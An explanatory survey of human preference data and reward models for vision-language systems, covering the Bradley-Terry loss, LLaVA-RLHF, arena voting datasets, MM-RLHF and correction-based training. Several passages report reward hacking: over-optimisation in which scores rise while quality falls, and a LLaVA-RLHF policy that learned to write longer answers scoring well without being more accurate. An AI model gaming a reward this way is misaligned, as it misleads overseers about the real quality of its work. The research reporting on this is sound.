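# Human preference data and reward models for vision-language systems

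## What preference data and reward models are, and what images change

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text or, in some systems, in both text and images. For example, someone can photograph a receipt and ask a question about it. *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical model into three components: an encoder that turns the image into numerical features, a projector that aligns those features with a language model, and the language model itself, which produces the answer.

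Developers train such a model in stages. It first learns general patterns from very large collections of text and captioned images (pretraining), then learns to answer questions from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). Many developers add a further stage, in which a person or another AI model compares two answers to the same image and question and picks the better one. The chosen answer and the rejected one form a preference pair, and a collection of such pairs is a preference dataset.

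Comparisons are useful where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), describes the classic RLHF recipe. Developers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they train the first model, now called the policy, to produce higher-scoring answers. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards one given answer, a word fragment at a time, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

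RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert groups it with supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, supplies the reward. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. With images, it also has to address factual accuracy, because often no simple program can check whether an answer fits the picture.

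### From comparisons to scores

Annotators who compare answers supply no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, then

P(first preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the first answer's lead grows. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

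loss = −ln P(chosen preferred) = ln(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score))

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, which leaves 31% for the second. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the annotator chose the first answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the annotator chose the second.

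Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. In the first case, where the label matches the reward model's prediction, it moves the two scores further apart. In the second, where the label contradicts the prediction, it narrows the gap and may reverse it. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the outcome the annotator did not choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The unexpected label therefore produces a gradient more than twice as large as the expected one, whether it reflects a real preference or a misclick.

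The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% and the same loss. Because each comparison concerns answers to one prompt, the whole scale can also shift from prompt to prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. If an answer about one photograph scores higher than an answer about another, the difference is not evidence that the first answer is better.

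Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the layer that picks the next word in an existing vision-language model with a small layer that outputs a single number, which makes it a scalar reward model. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained only the language model and the new scoring layer, keeping the image encoder and projector fixed, so their preference data changed how the system judges image features but not how it extracts them. A generative reward model instead writes its judgement as text. Recent papers disagree about which design is the norm. Li and colleagues call scalar reward models standard, while Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, describe a recent shift to generative ones.

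### What people do with a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and they report better instruction following and open-ended conversation.

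Developers can also use a reward model to build training pairs. They sample several answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model, and label a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. They then train the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that needs no reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N does not change the policy. The system samples N answers to the user's question and returns the one with the highest score, so it generates N times as much text for every question. Zang and colleagues found that this improved on the answers of their PPO-trained model. They also used the same reward model to clean training data. The lowest-scoring samples tended to have empty answers, invented details or text that belonged to another picture.

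All of these uses favour whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Reward over-optimisation means training or selecting so strongly for a reward model's score that the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that covers only the range in which true quality falls as the score rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on text-only models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against those. The true score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N.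 For best-of-N it followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and selecting beyond that point makes answers worse. Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the true scores, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Because the true scores also came from a model, the study can show the general pattern but not how soon human judges would notice a decline.

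### What an image adds

An answer can be fluent, polite and detailed and still contradict the picture. This is usually called hallucination, which here means a statement in an answer that the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of toast with no jam on it. When asked whether the jam was strawberry, an early vision-language model called LLaVA said that it was. The paper counts invented objects as hallucinations, along with false claims about colour, number, position and setting. It does not count general knowledge that goes beyond the picture, so an answer about a smoking chimney may discuss air pollution at length if it makes no false claim about the photograph.

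A judge of such answers therefore needs the picture. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "two brown horses beside a red fence" and a copy that changes "red" to "blue". The two captions have the same length and style, and a judge cannot tell from the wording which is right.

Reward models can nonetheless score well while making little use of the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, each on one of three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points when the researchers removed the images from both training and testing, and by 2.8 points when they removed them only from testing.

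The wording alone was evidently enough to predict most labels. In one of the datasets, POVID, the rejected answers were standard answers with hallucinations added, and these often included descriptions unrelated to the question. A reward model can learn to penalize such descriptions without checking them against the image. Researchers call this kind of feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being what makes an answer good. Shortcuts tend to fail on other data, and average accuracy dropped to 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets. The model trained on POVID, which was perfect on its own test pairs, fell as low as 47.8%, slightly below chance. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward model judges whether the text matches the image.

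Builders of text datasets commonly delete near-identical prompts, but when prompts include images, a repeated question such as "What is the person holding?" is a new task with each new photograph. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept repeated questions in *MM-RLHF* for this reason. They grouped their images by visual similarity and sampled from each group, cutting more than 10 million samples to about 30,000 prompts. The number of distinct questions is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's variety, and so is the number of images if the same few questions are asked about all of them.

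Finally, the answer itself may be an image. Wang and colleagues train one reward model for both image understanding and image generation. For understanding, it receives a question, an image and two written answers. For generation, it receives a caption and two generated images, and picks the one that better reflects the caption. Neither format accommodates an interleaved answer, which mixes text and images, such as a recipe with a generated picture after each step. Judging such an answer would require checking the text, the images and how well the two match.

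### LLaVA-RLHF, the first attempt

Preference training with a reward model reached vision-language models in September 2023, when Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first such model trained with RLHF. The system is now outdated, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and a language model from 2023, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the same scalar score and Bradley-Terry loss.

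Sun and colleagues started with LLaVA, the model that answered the question about jam. LLaVA had learned from roughly 150,000 conversations about images, all written by a version of GPT-4 that could process only text. GPT-4 had received captions and object positions instead of the pictures, and some of its conversations described things that were not there. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA again with questions and captions from human annotators mixed in. They then took 10,000 held-out conversations, sampled new versions of the last answer in each, and paid crowdworkers to compare them. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each.

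The crowdworkers were first asked which answer had fewer hallucinations, given the image. They were asked which was more helpful, or less incorrect, only if they saw a tie. Under this rule, a plain, accurate answer beats a richer one that gets a detail wrong. The task was not easy even for its designers. In one example from the instructions, about a cat on a couch, the label printed in the paper marks the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation below it, the first answer gets the cat's paws wrong and the second is accurate.

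Both questions fed a single label and a single reward model, whose score therefore cannot show whether an answer lost for being false or for being unhelpful. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, with a layer on top that turned its representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. The researchers trained it with the loss given above and then used PPO to maximise

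reward score − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from where it began, with β set to 0.1.

In early experiments, the reward model had inherited a poor match between vision and language from the model it was built on, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. The policy learned to write longer answers, which scored well without being more accurate. Sun and colleagues responded with Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), which gives the reward model extra text about the image in both training and use. For most questions this text was five captions written by people, and for some it was an annotator's written reasoning about the right answer. With the captions in its input, the reward model could catch a false claim by comparing the answer with the captions. The method also added a reward for correct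 answers to closed questions and a length penalty that was largest for long descriptions.

The paper compares the stages for the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality relative to text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, with answers graded from 0 to 6. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of visual abilities.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
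|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| With ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| With Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more appealing but did not change the hallucination score. Fact-RLHF improved both, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from those of the length adjustment and the reward for correct answers. Although the average score rose, the share of answers containing a hallucination did not fall. It was 67% before preference training and 68% after Fact-RLHF for the smaller model, and 55% and 57% for the larger one. This suggests that the score rose largely because the answers were more informative.

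Fact-RLHF also depends on images that people have already described, and a new photograph from a user's phone has no such description. The 10,000 judgements came from people, but GPT-4 wrote the questions in the conversations they judged, using captions of stock research images. For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only the first question of each conversation, because later turns might build on earlier hallucinations. The dataset records what crowdworkers thought of the answers, but not what people would have asked about their own pictures.

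## Choosing the images, questions and users the data will cover

A preference dataset holds judgements only about the requests its builders include, however careful the labelling, so the first decision is whose requests it should represent. Builders can reuse questions from existing training sets or collect them from people using a system.

### Reusing existing questions

Existing questions take less work to reuse than new ones take to write, and some come with reliable human answers. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran four vision-language models over a large pool of such questions and kept those on which the models disagreed, reasoning that disagreement marks complex or ambiguous cases, from which a model can learn most. They then sampled equally from each source dataset to get 300,000 questions and wrote a grading checklist for each.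 MM-RLHF also draws on existing collections but selects by visual similarity.

Neither method measures user demand. Disagreement between models shows that a question is hard for them, but users may almost never ask it. Equal sampling gives a collection of chart questions the same weight as a collection of everyday photographs, regardless of how often users upload each kind of image.

### Collecting questions and votes from users

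*WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors could upload an image and chat about it with two models side by side. Visitors voted for the better answer, or marked the two as tied or both bad, and could give a reason. The site revealed the models' names after the vote, although 1,440 of the paper's 8,076 votes came from comparisons that were not anonymous.

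Visitors picked a winner in 5,771 cases. They declared a tie in 979 and rejected both answers in 1,326, so 29% of the votes produced no preference pair. Conversations averaged 1.34 rounds, so at most about a third went past the first answer. Most questions asked the models to recognise, describe or analyse something. The most popular subject for images was entertainment, mainly games, films and television.

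Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) collected a larger set for *VisionArena* through Chatbot Arena, a free site where people already compared text-only models. If a visitor uploaded an image with the first message, the site picked two vision-language models and hid their names. The dataset contains 230,000 conversations from February to September 2024. The paper lists 38 models and 135 languages in its introduction, but 45 and 138 in its abstract and data table. Only 30,000 of the conversations include votes. These cover 17 models, 90 languages and 14,031 users, and average 1.3 turns each.

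The other 200,000 are mostly chats with a model the visitor chose. In a sample of 50,000 English ones, common requests included solving mathematics and coding problems, identifying paintings and places, reading data from tables and diagrams, explaining jokes and writing stories. Most questions required the model to read text in the image.

The conversations with votes contained more captioning, humour and creative writing, while those without votes contained more coding, homework and diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect that people who chose a particular model wanted free help with daily tasks. If so, the votes come disproportionately from people who were trying the models out, and much of the practical use has no preference labels.

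Little is known about the voters. Chatbot Arena required no registration. Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and questions that most users were probably in North America, Europe and East Asia and worked in scientific or technical fields. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards English speakers and people interested in multimodal research.

Privacy and safety rules narrowed the data further. Before release, the VisionArena team used automatic tools to remove content with human faces or identifying details, and the site ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content. The votes therefore provide little evidence about family photographs, or about when a model should refuse. Some builders collect data on refusals deliberately. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes SPA-VL as preference data for training models to refuse harmful requests and still help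 with safe ones.

Some evidence suggests that user conversations make better training material, although it comes from supervised fine-tuning. Chou and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and another on 100,000 of LLaVA's training conversations. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions, the first scored 43.0% and the second 27.9%. On a benchmark drawn from WildVision, they scored 56.9 and 10.4. But the VisionArena answers came from some of the strongest models of 2024, whereas GPT-4 had written LLaVA's without seeing the images, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the users' questions.

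### What self-selected votes can and cannot show

The votes are reasonably consistent with expert opinion. Four PhD students labelled 516 VisionArena comparisons, and the model ranking from their labels correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from visitors' votes. On a smaller set of 100, visitors and experts agreed 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between visitors and two experts on 100 WildVision samples.

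Recent models do about as well. Yu and colleagues tested five proprietary models on 1,200 votes from each site, again excluding ties. The models matched 74% to 79% of the VisionArena votes and 67% to 74% of the WildVision votes. Some of the remaining votes probably reflect personal taste or carelessness, which a judge could not predict from the answers.

A ranking of models can also depend on which users supply the questions. Lu and colleagues selected 500 test questions from their site, WildVision, and had a model judge the answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the site's leaderboard. Chou and colleagues found that WildVision's test had a correlation of 0.80 with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, while 500 questions from VisionArena had a correlation of 0.97. The two studies ranked different sets of models, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.80 is only suggestive, but we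 would expect it if the sites attracted different people with different questions.

Votes also reward presentation. To estimate how much, Chou and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. Each vision-language model gets a single strength, and a further term captures a difference in style:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ × z)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the normalised difference in the length of their answers, and γ is the estimated influence of length. γ was 0.46 for captioning, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.19 for homework. If two models are equally strong and the first answer is longer by one unit of z, the formula predicts that it wins 61% of captioning votes but only 55% of homework votes. The estimate is a correlation and does not separate a preference for length from a preference for detail, since longer captions may also contain more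 correct detail.

Captioning also had the lowest share of "both bad" votes, at 11%, compared with 31% for homework. Chou and colleagues suggest that when both captions are acceptable, voters choose between them based on style.

A vote is weak evidence of accuracy when the voter cannot check the answer. One WildVision user uploaded a medical image and asked what type of tumour it showed. Another asked whether architectural plans complied with the Ontario building code. Unless those users had the expertise to check the answers, their votes would record which answer sounded more convincing.

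### Five datasets side by side

Several well-known datasets use no voters. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), VLFeedback took its labels from proprietary models and RLAIF-V took its labels from openly available ones. Other builders make pairs by correcting mistakes. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for MMRB, a test of questions about several images. The table compares MMRB with four datasets already discussed.

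| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of questions | Source of labels | Turns | Images in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | 2023 | 10,000 comparisons | Written by GPT-4 from captions | Paid crowdworkers | Last answer of a conversation | No |
| WildVision, Lu and colleagues | 2024 | 8,076 votes | Site visitors | The same visitors | 1.34 on average | No |
| VisionArena (voted part), Chou and colleagues | 2024 | 30,000 votes | Site visitors | The same visitors | 1.3 on average | No |
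| MMRB (reward-model part), Cheng and colleagues | 2025 | 2,313 pairs | Existing multi-image datasets | Human corrections of GPT-4o's reasoning | Single | No |
| Checklist pool, Yu and colleagues | 2026 | 300,000 questions | Existing datasets | AI judge with checklists | Single | No |

The dataset sizes are in different units. WildVision's 8,076 votes yield 5,771 pairs, while each question in the checklist pool can yield up to four pairs for every model trained with it. In the two voting datasets, the people who asked the questions also judged the answers, so they didn't have to guess what the asker wanted, as hired annotators do.

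### Languages and regions

A dataset can include many languages and still cover some of them very thinly. Chou and colleagues say that many of VisionArena's languages have too few examples for a stable ranking of models. Even in Vietnamese, one of four languages they ranked separately, several models had fewer than 100 votes.

Pooling votes across languages is risky because a model's ranking can vary by language. InternVL2 ranked eighth of 17 in English conversations, fourth in Chinese and fourteenth in Russian. The model may be better at Chinese, or voters in each language may want different things. In either case, a reward model trained mostly on English votes has little information about the other languages.

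Reward models for generated images show a similar weakness. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, tested four of them on 500 random pairs of human-rated images from SEA-VL, a dataset of images relevant to Southeast Asian cultures. In each pair, people had rated one image higher. HPSv2 gave that image the higher score in 38% of pairs, ImageReward in 39%, UnifiedReward in 44% and VisionReward in 47%.

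Those figures look worse than chance, but the test counted a tie between two scores as a miss. It is also unclear from the paper whether both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and a reward model's scale can shift between prompts. Even so, the results are poor for models meant to be used unchanged in the region. The team still used UnifiedReward to filter the training data for its own regional models, because UnifiedReward ran more efficiently than VisionReward. Such a filter may discard examples that local people would prefer.

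For its evaluations, the same team had annotators translate 135 existing questions into six languages, starting from machine drafts. It also asked native speakers to write roughly 1,100 new questions in nine languages about photographs from the region, with instructions that favoured subjects such as local food, dress and religious practice. Translation is quicker, but it keeps the subjects of the original questions, so only newly written questions can cover what the original writers did not think to ask.

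### Detailed, specialist and multiple images

Some failures depend on small visual details. The errors that Lu and colleagues collected include misreadings of a restaurant sign, small text in a screenshot and Chinese characters in an artistic style. They attribute many failures to low image resolution or poor text reading. A dataset meant to cover such cases has to keep the original resolution for both annotators and models, because if neither can read a sign, the label can't show which model read it correctly.

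Chou and colleagues list medicine, geospatial work and visual assistance among the areas that VisionArena underrepresents. Covering these areas requires both new images and annotators who can judge the answers, such as people who can read X-rays.

VisionArena's site allowed only one image per conversation, so its data has no questions about several images, such as which of two photographs shows the more worn tyre. MMRB's questions have about six images on average. For its reward-model test, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning and people corrected the mistakes. The corrected version is the chosen answer, and the original is the rejected one.

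Eight models used as judges averaged 46.5% on these pairs in one answer order and 38.8% in another. GPT-4o-mini fell from 86% to 10% when the order changed, which suggests that it mostly chose by position. Order did not affect two scalar reward models, which score each answer separately, but they reached only 38% and 39%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the pairs test whether a judge notices a correction, which is narrower than general preference. Cheng and colleagues note that most of the reward models had no training data with several images.

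### Preferences that differ between people

Even a dataset that covers every language and image type can hide disagreement between users if their votes are pooled. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short caption and 40% a detailed one. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the pooled votes scores the short caption higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Best-of-N would then return the short caption to everyone, including the 40% who prefer the detailed one.

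Learning individual tastes requires many judgements from each person. VisionArena has about two votes per user, which is far too few.

*MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the related skill of using a preference the model has been told about. The benchmark has 10,017 questions about 111 people, animals, objects and characters. For each person, the model was given a sentence listing likes and dislikes, then a new picture and a question, such as which of the activities shown the person would enjoy most. One wrong option matched only the person's tastes and others matched only the picture, so the model had to combine the two.

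Openly available models answered 53% of these preference questions correctly on average, compared with 74% of questions about recognising a person. Proprietary models scored 37% and 69%, partly because several avoided questions about people. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, the preference scores fell to 46% for the openly available models and 35% for the proprietary ones. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier.

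Kim and colleagues generated the likes and dislikes from keyword lists and kept them fixed, so MMPB measures whether models can apply a stated taste. It contains no evidence about how real people's tastes differ or change, and neither does a voting dataset that stores only the winner.

### Auditing coverage before paying for labels

Labels are expensive, and most of these gaps are visible before anyone has labelled anything. A builder can check for them in six steps.

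1. **Describe the intended use.** List the expected user groups, languages, tasks, image types and number of images per question, with a rough share for each. Logs from a similar product, used with consent, are a better guide than the contents of public datasets.

2. **Classify a random sample of the candidate questions in the same way.** A model can do most of this, but people should check its work. In VisionArena, the model that sorted the questions found only 64% of the humour questions that a larger model identified.

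3. **Remove repeats and questions that need no image.** Count distinct images and distinct questions separately. In WildVision's chat data, Chou and colleagues found many duplicate prompts, and only a third of the images were unique. Then run a model on the questions without their images, and inspect those it still answers correctly.

4. **List what the collection process excludes.** Face removal, moderation, image resizing and a limit of one image per conversation all create gaps that a larger sample will not fill.

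5. **Set a minimum number of judgements for each important group.** For a preference rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98 / √n. One hundred independent judgements give a margin of about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. If 29% of comparisons produce no winner, as in WildVision, 400 usable pairs require about 560 comparisons.

6. **Run a small pilot with annotators from each group.** Give some pairs to several people and keep an anonymous identifier for each annotator. If people disagree more between groups than within them, pooled labels will hide a real difference, and the budget should include enough judgements to model the groups separately.

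## Collecting judgements from people

After choosing the questions, a builder has to decide what to ask annotators for. The simplest request is a vote for the better of two answers. Annotators can also rank several answers, score each one on separate criteria, correct the wrong words or write down their reasons. More detailed labels take longer to produce, but a reward model can learn from them why an answer lost.

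| Label | What the annotator does | What a reward model can learn from it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Picks the better of two answers | Which answer won | Reading two answers |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Which answer won in every pair | Reading and comparing all the answers |
| Separate scores | Rates each answer on each criterion | Which quality an answer lacked | One decision per answer and criterion, plus training in the scales |
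| Correction | Replaces the wrong words | Which words were wrong and what belongs there | Checking every claim against the image |
| Written reason | Explains a score or ranking | What to look for in other answers | Writing time |

Rankings provide less information than the number of pairs they produce suggests. Ranking n answers without ties gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six. But if an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows without any new judgement, and misjudging one answer can make three of the six pairs wrong. A ranking of four answers is one of 24 possible orders, so it holds about as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no decisions.

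### MM-RLHF step by step

The MM-RLHF dataset combines most of these labels. Zhang and colleagues took most of their 10 million samples from five collections of image questions, splitting longer conversations into single exchanges. They sorted the image questions into short (84% of the pool), long (12%) and multiple-choice (4%). A question counted as long if GPT-4o's answer exceeded 128 characters.

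The team set a new ratio of four long questions to five short and one multiple-choice. To choose among the candidates, they turned each image, or the first frame of each video, into numerical features with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then grouped the images and frames into 100 clusters and sampled equally from each.

This left 9,575 long questions, 12,063 short ones and 2,125 multiple-choice ones. Another 4,235 questions concerned videos and 1,999 concerned safety, for a total of 29,997. Some of the safety questions had images that the researchers had subtly altered to make a model describe things that were not there. The fixed ratio more than tripled the share of long questions, which are the slowest to judge.

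GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B each answered every image and safety question, and three models answered each video question. These were strong systems in 2024, but because the same few models wrote all the answers, a model's writing style could predict the label.

Annotators then scored every answer on three scales with five levels each:

- **Faithfulness** is whether the objects, their attributes and their relationships match the picture.
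- **Helpfulness** is whether the answer follows the user's instructions and gives useful information.
- **Ethics** covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

They noted a short reason for each score, ranked all the answers and explained the ranking.

The scales overlap. An answer reaches the top level for faithfulness only if it is exceptionally precise and includes useful additional details, so a brief answer with no errors can score lower on faithfulness than a longer one.

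The guidelines also told annotators to consider all the criteria in the ranking without saying how much each should count, so two people could give identical scores and still rank the answers differently. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for generated videos. Five professional annotators scored 64,390 pairs on motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. A fixed rule then turned the scores into a win, tie or loss, with small differences counting as ties. Such a rule lets the builder change how much each quality counts without paying for new labels.

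Ties need special treatment because they produce no preference pair. When all the answers to an MM-RLHF question were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one. When all were equally good, annotators made a worse version by inserting an error or, for multiple-choice questions, giving a wrong option. This keeps questions that a voting site would lose, but the human-written answers may differ in style from the models' answers, and the inserted errors may not be the ones that models make.

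### What the MM-RLHF labels cost

The 25,762 image and safety questions had four model answers each, which gives at most 154,572 pairs. The 4,235 video questions had three each, which gives at most 12,705. Zhang and colleagues report just over 120,000 pairs, or about 72% of the combined maximum of 167,277. They use only pairs with different ranks, so ties probably account for much of the gap, which averages about 1.6 pairs per question.

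More than 50 annotators worked on the dataset for two months. Eight specialists checked samples and sent poor ones back to be redone. The paper's main text gives an average of more than eight minutes per long question, but its appendix gives six. The 9,575 long questions would have taken about 1,280 hours at eight minutes each, or roughly 26 hours for each of 50 annotators, and about 960 hours at six minutes each.

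To compare the cost of detailed labels with that of simple votes, suppose for illustration that annotators earn $15 an hour. Eight minutes of work then costs $2. If the question yields six pairs, each costs about 33 cents, close to the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid for LLaVA-RLHF. Detailed labels may therefore cost little more per pair than votes, although six overlapping pairs contain less information than six independent ones.

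Zhang and colleagues justify the expense of human annotation with examples in which an AI judge went wrong. One geometry question asked for the length of a side but gave too little information to work it out. Two of the models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, as judge, ranked one of these wrong answers highest. The human annotators noticed that the question had no solution. Such examples show that people can catch errors an AI judge misses, but not how often they do, and the paper gives no rate of agreement between its annotators.

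### Correcting the wrong words

When annotators rank answers, a long answer with one false detail may lose to a vaguer one, and the label does not show which detail was wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators correct the answer and used the corrected version as the chosen answer, as MMRB later did.

The paper divides the difference between two answers into three parts: the quality that people care about, features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. All three differ when two models write the answers, but if a person changes only the false words in an answer, almost everything else stays the same, so a model trained on the pair has fewer shortcuts to learn.

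The dataset is small, with about 1,400 prompts. The answers came from Muffin, a vision-language model whose language component has 13 billion parameters. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages each, for a total of about 3,700 corrections. Of these, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The rest involved attributes, actions and other details.

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin on these pairs directly, with no separate reward model. They used a variant of DPO, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to scores calculated from the policy itself:

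answer's score = β × (L under the policy − L under the starting model)

In ordinary DPO, L is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer's score therefore rises as training makes that answer more likely than it was at the start. The variant, dense direct preference optimisation (DDPO), gives corrected tokens more weight:

L = (U + γ × C) / (u + γ × c)

Here U and C are the summed log-probabilities of the unchanged and corrected tokens, and u and c are the numbers of those tokens. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 5. In an answer with 90 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens have 36% of the total weight (50 out of 140), instead of the 10% they would have if all tokens were weighted equally. Dividing by the total weight keeps answers from gaining an advantage by being longer.

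To measure the effect, human annotators looked for hallucinations in answers to 146 test questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error. Before preference training, the researchers also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of image questions with short human answers, and measured its effect separately.

| Training | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
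| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| With VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| With VQAv2 and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| With VQAv2 and corrections, DDPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, which is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Hallucinations of all kinds fell by 26% in relative terms, and half of that fall came from VQAv2. The corrections seem to account for the improvement on objects, since VQAv2 alone did not reduce object errors. The evidence for the special loss, DDPO, is weaker, because its overall result differs from ordinary DPO's by two percentage points, or about three answers out of 146.

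Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 hallucination comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on as few as 200 of their own corrected answers gave a similar hallucination rate. Corrections may well be more informative than votes, but this test also favours them because the corrected answers were Muffin's own and so targeted its mistakes, while the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons used another model's answers.

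Correcting the model's own answer may have another advantage over writing an ideal answer from scratch. When the researchers fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, a stronger system, its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that the model had learned to give more detail than it could recognise in the images. Ideal answers written by annotators could have the same effect, whereas a correction keeps most of what the model could already produce.

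People want more than accuracy from an answer. After training on factual corrections, the LLaVA-Bench score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. Such corrections don't record which of two accurate answers is more useful.

### Written feedback

Written reasons can cover both accuracy and usefulness. GPT-4o expanded the MM-RLHF annotators' brief reasons before they were used to train a reward model. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made longer feedback central to its dataset. The dataset has 200,000 items covering text, images, audio and video, with prompts from 24 existing datasets and answers from 27 models.

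People and proprietary AI models labelled the data together. They scored answers from 0 to 3 on several criteria, such as following the prompt, obeying physical and logical rules, and giving enough information. They also wrote a critique of each answer and suggested how to improve it.

Ji and colleagues used this text to train a feedback model. When the original model answered a new question, the feedback model generated a critique of the answer, and the original model revised it. The first and revised answers formed a new preference pair, so annotators did not have to write feedback on every answer used in training.

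For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, DPO on the annotated preferences lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 90.0 to 88.2. DPO on the same number of pairs made from feedback raised it to 97.4. The feedback pairs had a much smaller advantage for the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 98.4 with the annotated preferences and 100.3 with the feedback pairs.

GPT-4o preferred the revised answers to the originals 57.8% of the time when the trained feedback model wrote the criticism, but only 44.8% of the time when the original model criticised itself. Because AI models wrote some of the training feedback, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from human feedback.

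### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict. If a user uploads a photograph of a dangerous stunt and asks how to copy it, a refusal is safe but unhelpful. A single label per pair of responses would merge the two judgements, as LLaVA-RLHF's label did with accuracy and helpfulness.

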